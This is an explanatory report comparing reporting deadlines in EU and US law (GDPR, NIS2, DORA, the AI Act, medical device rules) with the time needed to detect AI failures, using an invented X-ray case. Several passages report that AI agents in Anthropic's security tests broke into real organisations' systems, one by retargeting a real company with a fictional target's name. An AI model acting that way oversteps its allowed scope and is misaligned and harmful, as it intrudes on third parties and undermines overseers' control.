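# Reporting deadlines for AI failures and the time it takes to detect them

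## What a reporting deadline is made of

Many laws require an organisation to report a failure in something it makes or runs to a public authority within a fixed number of hours or days. Such duties are long established in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, and legislators have since extended them to data breaches, cyberattacks and artificial intelligence. The period allowed is the reporting clock, and the event that starts it is the trigger. Most clocks start at awareness, when the organisation learns of the failure. An AI failure may be old by then, because the system's output can remain plausible long after it has become wrong.

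In an invented case, a company sells hospitals an AI system that reads chest X-rays and moves urgent ones to the front of the queue. On 3 March one hospital replaces its scanners. The new images are slightly darker than those the system was trained on, and it starts missing some collapsed lungs. In June a radiologist complains about a missed case, and the hospital's help desk files the complaint as a one-off. On 1 December an analyst at the company, preparing the annual figures, notices that the system flags far fewer collapsed lungs at this hospital than a year earlier. Engineers trace the drop to the scanners, lawyers conclude that a patient was seriously harmed, and the company reports to the regulator on 15 December. The report is on time, because the law in this example allows fifteen days from the day the company notices the problem.

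### The stages of a failure

| Stage | What happens in the invented case | Date | Days since onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | The system starts to miss collapsed lungs | 3 March | 0 |
| First signal | A radiologist complains | 16 June | 105 |
| Detection | The analyst sees the drop | 1 December | 273 |
| Attribution to a cause | Engineers identify the new scanners | 8 December | 280 |
| Decision that it is reportable | Lawyers find serious harm to a patient | 11 December | 283 |
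| Report | The regulator receives the notice | 15 December | 287 |

The detection latency, the time from onset until the responsible organisation finds the failure, is 273 days here. The reporting clock covers only the 14 days after detection, about 5% of the total delay. If the legislature had allowed one day instead of fifteen, the regulator would have heard at most thirteen days sooner. It would have heard about five months sooner if the analyst had run the same comparison at the start of July.

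The first signal of a failure is often a person's complaint, and complaints are easy to misfile. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Attribution can also come much later than detection, or be revised. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, identified the incidents the next day and contacted the organisations on 27 July. When it published its account on 30 July, it attributed the incidents mainly to a misconfiguration that had left the test machines connected to the internet. By September,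 after studying the records more closely, it also blamed the models' biased reasoning and reckless persistence with the task, so a law requiring a settled cause within days would have obtained only the July explanation.

### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting deadline has seven parts. The time limit gets most of the attention, but a law must also specify which events count, who reports them, to whom, what starts the clock, what the report must contain, and what happens to those who fail to file it.

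A deadline can become irrelevant if the rule is loosely worded about which events must be reported. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and found that companies used such gaps. When the road safety regulator left unclear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the faults were safety-related, and one later recalled vehicles for the disputed fault. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, and companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. A 24-hour deadline would have changed nothing in these cases, because the companies read the rules as not requiring a report.

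Deciding who should report is harder for AI than for most products, because the party that builds a system and the party that uses it each see part of what it does. The EU's AI Act, the main European law on the subject, defines both parties in *Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* confirms that the July 2026 amendments did not change either definition. In the invented case, the X-ray company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer, and the June complaint reached the hospital but not the company. That is roughly what one would expect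 from other products. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time.

Who receives a report affects what people are willing to admit. America's aviation regulator handed its voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System to NASA, which has no power over airlines. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined a similar scheme that NASA runs for railways, so a neutral recipient is evidently not enough to get companies to join.

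If a deadline ran from the onset of an incident, it would often pass before anybody knew there was something to report. This is the practical case for starting the clock at awareness, but doing so has a drawback. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that the European duties to report serious AI incidents all begin when a company knows about the incident, and that finding out can be expensive. Anthropic didn't find a fourth break-in, which dated from January, until August.

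Whether a regulator can see that kind of delay depends on what the report contains. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a common framework of 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. Seven are mandatory, including the type of harm, its severity and the AI system's connection to the incident. The European Commission's template asks for a start date, an end date and a date of detection, which is enough to calculate detection latency. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the template doesn't define those dates, so the "end" might be the day engineers repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. They propose that reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. That seems a sensible minimum, since the X-ray company could give its detection date exactly but might only be able to guess when the failure began.

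Penalties enforce the other parts of a reporting deadline, but they also give people a reason not to report. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

### What a fast report is for

A regulator might want a report quickly for several reasons, and they do not call for the same speed.

Reporting needs to be fastest when its purpose is to limit harm, provided that the harm is still going on and someone can reduce it. The European Union (2022) reasons in its NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity that swift reporting helps to contain an incident's spread and lets the affected organisation ask for help. A notice for this purpose has to tell the authority little more than that there is an incident.

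Warning others takes a bit longer. A second hospital that owns the same X-ray system and is about to buy the same scanners needs to know the product, the version and the symptom. It can act before anyone has proven the cause. But a warning that named the wrong product would lead hospitals to switch off a system that works, so it may be worth taking a few days to check.

How much evidence is available depends on how long the logs are kept. To retrace a failure, an investigator needs the system's inputs and outputs, the model version and the configuration at the time. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organisations record all of these, but acknowledge that privacy is a reason to collect less and keep less. If the X-ray company deletes its logs after 180 days, then on 1 December it has nothing from before early June. The records of the first three months are gone, and even a report filed within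 the hour could not recover them.

Learning is usually the slowest purpose of reporting to fulfil, because investigators may take weeks or months to establish a cause that holds up. Spotting trends across many incidents is an exception. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a model for recognising when a type of incident enters a new phase, and the model works best with real-time or near-real-time reports. Detection latency distorts this data even when every company reports on time. A failure that began in March and reaches the database in December will look like a December event unless the report gives the start date.

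Legislators deal with these different speeds through staged reporting, in which a short early notice is followed by fuller reports as the investigation proceeds. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, a notification with a first assessment within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Under the directive, governments should also make sure that reporting does not pull staff away from handling the incident, a fair worry when the same few engineers would do both. Wei and Heim think a phased duty may suit severe AI incidents too, since the first notice lets officials judge whether to step in while the developer is still investigating.

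Reports also help to hold organisations to account. For this purpose, accurate records matter more than speed. Accountability is hard to combine with learning, because people who expect a fine have reason to say little, and Wei and Heim found few systems that pursued both aims. Accountability can still prevent harm. Wei and Heim cite research that found consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general, possibly because the prospect of reporting deterred careless practice.

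### What counts as an AI failure

Reporting deadlines work best for sudden malfunctions. If an update crashes a hospital's scheduling system, staff notice within minutes and nobody disputes when it happened.

When a system loses accuracy gradually because conditions have become less like the data it learned from, each week's results are only slightly worse than the last. Any date of onset is then partly a convention, such as the first week in which the error rate passed some limit. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of deciding when one incident begins and ends, and whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. The answer affects reporting because each recurrence may start a new deadline if it counts as a new incident.

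A discriminatory pattern may include no single event that looks like a failure. A hiring system that marks down older applicants can produce thousands of rejections that are each defensible alone, and the fault appears only when someone compares age groups. A definition of an incident can cover such patterns. In the OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" and explain that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

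The last kind of failure involves AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision by taking actions such as running programs or sending messages. An agent can fail by working competently on the wrong target. In one of the tests Anthropic described, the agent's job was to break into a fictional company. It had trouble reaching the simulated target, found a real company with the same name on the internet, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. A monitor that checked only for crashes or unfinished tasks would not have flagged this, because the agent was still pursuing its assignment.

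Any of these failures may or may not hurt someone. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not: the radiologist spots the collapsed lung that the system overlooked, and the patient gets treatment in time. Usage varies here. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, while Perset and Aranda keep "incident" for actual harm and place near misses among "hazards". The AI Act's term is serious incident, which the European Commission's text defines as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

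- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

That definition excludes near misses. This affects when reports are made, because near misses are far more common than serious harm and often come before it. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A duty to report near misses might have required a notice about the X-ray system in June, if anyone had recognised the complaint as a near miss. It would also send regulators many reports about trivial events. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* favours encouraging companies to report near misses rather than requiring them to, for instance by protecting them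 from liability when they disclose voluntarily.

### Two places to intervene

The X-ray company met its deadline, but the regulator still learned of the failure nine months late. Legislators could respond in the deadline itself, and would then have to decide how it should treat a failure found long after it began. The law might apply the ordinary deadline unchanged, give the company longer to reconstruct what happened in the months before detection, or require it to explain the delay.

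The other question is whether the law should regulate detection time. It could do so indirectly through post-market monitoring, the planned collection of data on how a product performs in use. A recital to the AI Act, in the AI Act Explorer, presents such monitoring as a way to deal in good time with risks from systems that continue to learn after release. A more direct rule would set a maximum time for finding certain failures. Sidhu and colleagues want organisations to set targets for their average detection time, in proportion to the risk, and to escalate when they miss them, for example by bringing in outside auditors, but they don't propose a legal limit. The case for a binding limit depends on whether a careful organisation could have found the failure sooner at a reasonable cost, which is not obvious for a hospital help desk with a single complaint in June.

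## Deadlines for data breaches, cyberattacks and online platforms

Cybersecurity law sets some of the shortest reporting deadlines, and a bank may have as little as four hours. An AI system that leaks customer records or goes down can fall under several of these rules at once, even though legislators did not write them for AI.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers breaches of personal data, and NIS2 covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms, and the Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of software and connected devices. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, has a rule for listed companies. Congress passed the Cyber Incident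 Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 but left the details to a rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

| Law | What an organisation must report | Trigger | First report | Later reports | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Awareness | 72 hours | Missing details, in phases | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
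| NIS2 | A significant incident | Awareness | 24 hours | Notification at 72 hours, final report a month after that | At least €10 million or 2% for essential organisations, €7 million or 1.4% for important ones |
| DORA | A major computer incident | Classification as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | Within 72 hours of the first report, then within a month | Left to member states |
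| Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident in a product | Awareness | 24 hours | Notification at 72 hours, then a final report | €15 million or 2.5% |
| SEC rule | A material cybersecurity incident | The company's finding that it is material | Four business days | Amendment with missing facts | No fixed sum |
| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure organisation | Reasonable belief that it happened | 72 hours | Updates as new facts emerge | No fixed sum; subpoena and civil action |
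| DSA, Article 18 | A suspected crime threatening someone's life or safety | Awareness of the information | "Promptly" | None | 6% of worldwide turnover |

Where the table gives both a sum and a percentage, the maximum fine is whichever is higher. NIS2 is a directive, so each member state writes its own law to carry it out, and the NIS2 figures are the lowest maximum fine that law can set.

### Personal data

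Article 33 of the GDPR, in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, requires the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) to notify the authority "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after becoming aware of a breach. A company that has the facts on the first evening therefore shouldn't wait for the third day. The 72-hour limit is fairly soft, since a company can report late if it gives reasons for the delay. Those reasons only have to cover the time after the company became aware of the breach. If it takes nine months to notice a leak and then reports it in two days, it doesn't have to explain the nine months under Article 33.

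The GDPR defines a breach as a failure of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access. A breach can be accidental, as when a clerk emails a patient list to the wrong address. A chatbot that shows one customer another customer's messages would normally count too. The X-ray system's errors probably would not, because the system misread the images but did not lose, alter or disclose them. The same goes for most AI failures of accuracy or fairness, so the GDPR's reporting deadline, the best known in Europe, does not apply to them.

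A controller must report a breach unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, and even then it must keep a record that the authority can inspect. The controller notifies the national data protection authority or, if the breach crosses borders, a lead authority, as explained in *Guidelines 9/2022* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together. The notification must describe the nature of the breach, its likely consequences and the controller's response, with approximate numbers of people and records where possible. If the controller does not have all of this at once, it can send the information in phases. The article does not list the date on which the breach began, so unless a national form has a field for it, a complete notification can leave out the detection latency.

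Many breaches happen at a processor, a company that handles data for the controller, such as a cloud provider. The processor must tell the controller "without undue delay", but the rule sets no number of hours and makes no exception for low risks. The law firm Bird & Bird, in an analysis on Conventus Law, counts the missing exception as a burden that reformers have left alone. But a processor often can't tell how sensitive a file is, so the rule leaves that judgment to the controller. A hospital that sends scans to an AI supplier's servers would usually be the controller, with the supplier as its processor, so Article 33 requires the supplier to notify the hospital. In the X-ray case, the information had to go from a radiologist in the hospital to the company that built the system, and Article 33 doesn't require that.

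### Cyber incidents in the EU

NIS2 defines a significant incident as any event that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. This includes some near misses. A power failure can also qualify. The incident doesn't have to be an attack, since the 24-hour early warning must indicate whether the organisation suspects a malicious act.

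A hospital whose AI system crashed and halted admissions might well have to report under NIS2. It is less clear whether a system that stays online but gives worse answers would count. The directive refers to events that compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. One could argue that a triage service that misses collapsed lungs has lost its integrity, but that stretches the term, which security engineers normally use for tampering and corruption.

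DORA gives a financial firm four hours to report an incident after deciding that it is major. The firm bases that decision on criteria such as the number of clients affected, the length of the outage, the data lost and the cost. Starting the deadline at that decision spares firms from reporting minor incidents, but it could reward them for delaying the decision. DORA limits the delay by also requiring the report within 24 hours of the firm becoming aware of the incident, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

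The technical standards under DORA make an exception for incidents that turn out to be major only later. The firm then has four hours from the new classification to report the incident, however long ago it first noticed the problem. Suppose a bank's fraud filter starts to block a few more legitimate payments each week. Staff log it as a minor fault in the first week and find in the seventh that it has affected a large share of customers. The bank is on time if it reports within four hours of that finding. Slow AI failures would often fall under this exception.

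Another part of those standards suits such failures better. It counts small incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, share an apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. Most firms have to check for this every month. Few other provisions in these laws require anyone to look for a pattern across minor events. The rule works only if staff recorded those events as incidents, but the hospital help desk in the X-ray case filed its complaint as a one-off.

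The Cyber Resilience Act is the newest of these regimes. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents through a shared platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. An incident is severe if it affects or could affect a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could let in malicious code. Both require a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The final report is due a month after the fuller notice for an incident, and 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability. Waiting for the fix is sensible because a detailed account of an unfixed flaw is most useful to attackers.

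These duties overlap. Chatzitheodorou's *Four clocks, one incident* describes software sold around medical devices, where a single incident may start reporting deadlines under NIS2, the GDPR, the Cyber Resilience Act and the EU's medical device rules. Chatzitheodorou thinks the main practical risk is the first filing rather than the timing, because that filing may become the official record and regulators may measure every later report and customer notice against it. This is a problem for staged reports because early findings often change, as Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins did. A company that expected an authority to hold its first report against it would have good reason to include as little as possible.

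### Investors and infrastructure in the United States

The SEC's rule, adopted in 2023, is meant to inform investors. A listed company must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. The company must decide this "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but the rule, unlike DORA, sets no outer limit. If a company found a break-in on Monday 5 October 2026 and decided on Friday 23 October that it was material, disclosure would be due on Thursday 29 October, 24 days after discovery. The legality of that timing would depend on whether the company had a good reason to take 18 days to decide.

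Attackers can read the public disclosure, so the rule lets companies leave out technical details that would hamper their response. The Attorney General can also postpone a filing that would endanger national security or public safety. The SEC's definition covers "unauthorized" occurrences on a company's information systems. A model that loses accuracy unnoticed while doing its authorised job does not easily fit this definition, even if the resulting losses are large enough to matter to shareholders.

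CIRCIA is closer to the European laws. Once a final rule takes effect, it will require organisations in critical infrastructure to report to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a substantial incident has occurred, and within 24 hours of paying a ransom. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and estimated it would cover about 316,000 organisations. Congress had expected the final version by October 2025, but CISA moved its target to May 2026. If an organisation doesn't report, CISA can ask it for information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the matter to the Justice Department for a civil action.

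### The proposal for 96 hours

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the GDPR's deadline for reporting data breaches as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, controllers would have 96 hours instead of 72, and the threshold for reporting would rise. They would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to pose a high risk. The Commission also proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, where an organisation could file one report that satisfies several laws.

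The extra day makes almost no difference to a failure that went unnoticed for months, like the one in the X-ray case. Article 33 already lets a controller send what it has and complete the report later, so an extra day to check facts could mostly just reduce hurried filings.

The new threshold would probably matter more, as Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) argues from a security vendor's point of view, because it reverses the default. Today a controller that can't tell how serious a breach is must generally report it, because it can't show that a risk is unlikely. Under the proposal, it could wait until a high risk looked likely. If an AI assistant exposed fragments of customers' conversations and there was no sign yet of who had read them, the regulator might not be told.

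The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft by the body that represents national governments, keeps the duty to assess and document every breach. It also provides for common lists of circumstances that do and do not create a high risk. An authority could still find the smaller breaches, but only by asking for a company's files.

Bright Defense reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, backed both the longer period and the higher threshold in a joint opinion of 11 February 2026. They expected the changes to reduce administrative work without weakening protection. They objected to the package's narrower definition of personal data, which the Council has since dropped.

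The single entry point has met more resistance. According to Taylor Wessing, member states questioned its security, its technical feasibility and its fit with national systems, and worried that it could become a single point of failure. A European store of reports on recent breaches, some not yet repaired, would also be an attractive target for attackers. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of a March 2026 Parliament briefing, the entry point changes how organisations submit reports but leaves the content and deadlines as they are, apart from the GDPR's. Staff would still have to work out which laws applied and meet the shortest deadline.

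Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that trade unions, consumer organisations and civil society groups see the whole package as a historic setback for digital rights, while business has welcomed it.

The Council had planned to settle its position in June 2026, but AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, an update from a Czech trade association, reports that Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The governments reached agreement on 21 October, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their text keeps the 96-hour deadline and the high-risk threshold, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). It replaces the central entry point with one in each country, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that there would also be an EU-level information point. Germany, Austria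 and Estonia voted against the text. According to KIberblick, Germany's main complaint was weak protection of trade secrets, so the vote is weak evidence of opposition to the breach deadline.

Parliament has not yet adopted its position. MediaLaws' *digital omnibus legislative tracker* lists a 10 November vote by the internal market committee on its opinion, and Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can start only after that. Taylor Wessing reads the Commission's proposal as delaying the GDPR changes until the entry point is running, 18 to 24 months after the law enters into force. On that reading, even a quick deal in mid-2027 would leave the 72-hour rule in place until about the end of 2028.

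### Why cyber clocks are short

An intruder who notices that the company has found the break-in may copy more data, encrypt the backups or delete the logs. The hours just after detection can therefore be the most dangerous of the incident, and outside help is most useful then. NIS2 accordingly calls for the national response team to reply to an early warning within 24 hours where possible, with advice if the organisation wants it.

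When an AI system fails without an attacker, the failure doesn't get worse because someone has noticed it. The X-ray system doesn't miss more collapsed lungs once an analyst has spotted the drop. If it harms patients at a steady rate, cutting a day from the time after detection prevents as much harm as cutting a day from the time before it. The risk that an attacker will react supports reporting deadlines in hours for break-ins, but it is no reason to care more about the reporting deadline than about detection latency when a model drifts.

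The second reason for haste is to protect other potential victims, and it applies to AI much better than the first. Attackers reuse their methods, so a report from the first victim can let others close the same hole. Shared software can also spread harm without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. A faulty change to an AI model that thousands of companies rely on can likewise reach all of them on the same day. But reporting to the regulator may not be the fastest way to warn them. A developer that knows its customers can write to them and restore the old version within hours. An official report is more useful if the developer doesn't know who uses the model, prefers to keep quiet, or has competitors whose products may share the flaw.

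A local failure has fewer potential victims. Only hospitals with the new scanners needed to hear about the X-ray problem, but a 24-hour notice could not have identified them because the engineers had not yet found the cause.

People whose data have been stolen can change a password or block a card if they hear in time. Someone rejected by a faulty hiring system can do less in the first 72 hours. They need to learn of the fault before the job is filled or the period for a legal challenge ends, which usually takes weeks or months.

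Some AI failures also need less secrecy than security flaws. Cybersecurity authorities often withhold the details of a flaw until there is a fix, and the Cyber Resilience Act lets a response team delay passing a report to its counterparts in exceptional cases. Nobody can exploit the news that an X-ray system does badly on dark images, so a regulator could publish it immediately. But a failure that any user can provoke, such as a chatbot revealing other people's files when given a certain sentence, is in effect a vulnerability, and the reasons for a short, confidential cyber report apply to it in full.

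These deadlines also apply when the AI system is the intruder. In one of Anthropic's tests, the agent accessed rows in a real company's database. If the company had been in the EU and those rows had contained personal data, it would itself have had to report the breach under the GDPR. The 72-hour deadline would presumably have started running when Anthropic contacted the company on 27 July, unless it had already noticed the break-in.

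### Online platforms

The Digital Services Act sets no general deadline for reporting incidents. The nearest equivalent is Article 18, which applies to hosting services, meaning companies that store what their users upload. A hosting service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting that someone has committed, is committing or is likely to commit a crime that threatens a person's life or safety. The article doesn't define "promptly" in hours, but in an emergency it may require faster reporting than a fixed limit would. For example, a company that learned of an attack planned for the same evening could not wait 24 hours to report it.

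Article 18 covers what users do, so if a platform's own recommendation system started steering teenagers towards videos about self-harm, there might be no suspected crime to report. The DSA addresses such failures through periodic review. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks from their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year. The assessment covers illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and the protection of minors. The platforms must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit every year.

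Yearly review suits problems that appear only in aggregate, such as a discriminatory pattern in hiring. A platform must also assess these risks before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on them, which could catch some faults before they reach anyone.

The weakness is that a failure between reviews can go unreported until the next one. Suppose a platform completes its assessment in August and a change to its recommendation system goes wrong in September. Engineers notice in October and fix it in November. The DSA does not oblige the platform to tell the European Commission in October, although the Commission can demand information at any time and can fine a platform that fails to manage its risks. The failure should appear in the next assessment, the following August. The platform sends that assessment to the Commission on completion, but may wait until three months after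 the audit report to publish it. The Commission could therefore learn of the failure ten months after the platform's engineers did, and the public later still, even if the platform met every deadline.

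## Deadlines for medical devices and AI systems

Makers of medical devices in the EU must report serious incidents individually, usually within 15 days. The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems has the same structure and repeats some of the wording. The X-ray system in the invented case could fall under both laws, because software that helps doctors diagnose patients normally counts as a medical device.

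### Medical devices

Article 87 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its device caused the incident, or that this is reasonably possible. The report is due within 15 days of the manufacturer learning of the incident, even if the cause is still unclear. The limit is 10 days if someone has died or suffered an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious public health threat, such as a fault that puts many patients at imminent risk of death.

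The X-ray company noticed its problem on 1 December and reported it on 15 December. If the injured patient's deterioration was unanticipated and the reporting period began on 1 December, Article 87 required a report by 11 December, so the company was four days late.

The regulation also covers near misses. A malfunction or a loss of performance is a serious incident if it might have led to death or serious deterioration in health, so a collapsed lung that the system missed and a radiologist caught could be reportable. A manufacturer that can't tell whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway, within the same time limits. If the hospital had passed the June complaint on to the company, these rules might well have led to a report in the summer.

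Diagnostic software fits this scheme poorly because it makes mistakes even when it works as designed. If the instructions state that a system finds 90% of collapsed lungs, a single miss isn't clearly a malfunction. A manufacturer could reasonably attribute it to the expected 10%, and do the same with each later miss while the true detection rate fell to 70%.

Article 88 partly fills this gap with trend reporting. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not serious, or in expected side effects, if the rise could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks. But Article 88 doesn't specify how many days the manufacturer has to report, and the manufacturer chooses the statistical method.

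In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the ordinary limit from 15 days to 30, which is already the limit in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration's rules, in 21 CFR Part 803, give a manufacturer 30 calendar days to report, even for a death, after it becomes aware of information that reasonably suggests a reportable event has occurred. A reportable event is a death or serious injury to which the device may have contributed, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again.

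The American limit falls to five working days when an event requires remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The rule mentions trend analysis as one way a manufacturer may learn that such action is necessary. The X-ray company made its discovery this way, when the analyst compared one year's figures with another's.

American hospitals must also report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days. If the patient in the June complaint had been seriously injured, and the hospital had recognised that the system might have contributed, the company should have heard by about the end of June. If the radiologist had caught the error in time, the hospital would not have had to report it, because the FDA encourages but does not require hospitals to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

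### From devices to AI systems

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

| Point | Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Manufacturer | Provider |
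| Harm that nearly happened | Included | Excluded |
| Causal link that requires an immediate report | Established or reasonably possible | Established or reasonably likely |
| Ordinary limit | 15 days after the manufacturer becomes aware | 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware |
| 10-day limit | Death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | Death |
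| 2-day limit | Serious public health threat | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Incomplete first report | Allowed | Allowed |
| Doubt about whether to report | Report anyway | No rule |
| Many similar incidents | Periodic summaries possible | No rule |
| Recalls and other safety corrections | Separate report, normally in advance | No separate report |

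Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious injury immediately once it establishes that its system was the likely cause, and no later than 15 days after learning of the injury. Suppose a provider learns on 1 June that its system may have seriously injured someone, and its engineers establish on 5 June that the system was the likely cause. The report is due on 5 June or very soon after. If the engineers are still unsure on 16 June, the provider must report anyway. For a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects the system was responsible, and within 10 days at the latest.

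Most of the differences make the AI rule narrower. A link that is reasonably possible may still be unlikely, so a device manufacturer may have to report earlier in an investigation than an AI provider. AI providers also have no instruction to report when in doubt, even though the harms in the AI Act's definition are harder to recognise than a death or an injury. The definition, in Article 3(49), covers infringements of fundamental rights, which a provider may need lawyers to identify. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes broad criticism from industry that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined.

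The AI rule, on the other hand, could be stricter because it mentions the deployer. If a hospital's knowledge counts, the provider's 15 days may start before the provider has heard about the incident, whereas under Article 87 only the manufacturer's knowledge counts.

The 2-day limit covers widespread infringements, which can be among the slowest failures to detect. A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms people's collective interests in several member states, for example when one company does the same unlawful thing in at least three of them at once. A hiring system that marks down older applicants in France, Spain and Poland could qualify. The pattern might take years to find, and the provider would then have two days to report it, which is very little time to decide whether a statistical difference amounts to unlawful discrimination.

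The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later, though Article 73 sets no date for the complete version. The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This requires some care because the obvious way to test a suspected cause is to retrain the model or change its settings. A provider that keeps an exact copy of the faulty version could probably test such changes and still preserve the evidence.

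Article 73 also requires the national market surveillance authority, which polices product safety, to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notification. The authority must inform the Commission of every serious incident immediately.

Latham & Watkins, another law firm, puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 73 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Sectors with their own reporting rules

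Article 73 requires much less reporting for medical devices than for other high-risk systems. If an AI system is a medical device or a device's safety component, the AI Act requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The provider reports deaths and injuries under the Medical Device Regulation. The X-ray company would therefore report the missed collapsed lungs under Article 87 of that regulation. It would also need to report under Article 73 if, for instance, the system missed far more cases in women than in men and this breached EU equality law.

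This mostly avoids duplicate reports without losing any, because the device rules on injury are stricter than the AI Act's. The other exception applies to systems for Annex III uses whose providers already have EU reporting obligations "equivalent" to the AI Act's. It too leaves only fundamental rights infringements to report under Article 73, but the paragraph doesn't list the equivalent laws, so we can't assume that no reports will be lost.

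If a cybersecurity law counted as equivalent, some failures might go unreported under either law. For example, a model that controls part of an electricity network could lose accuracy and damage property without any intrusion or outage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), describes the same weakness in countries that handle AI incidents through older reporting systems. These systems still cover only the kinds of events they were designed for, so an AI incident without a data breach, an outage or a suspicious transaction may require no report, however severe it is. A test of equivalence should therefore compare the events that two laws cover as well as their deadlines.

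### Whether Article 73 applies yet

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the pending data protection package. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), leaves the wording of Article 73 unchanged and does not postpone it. The law does delay Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

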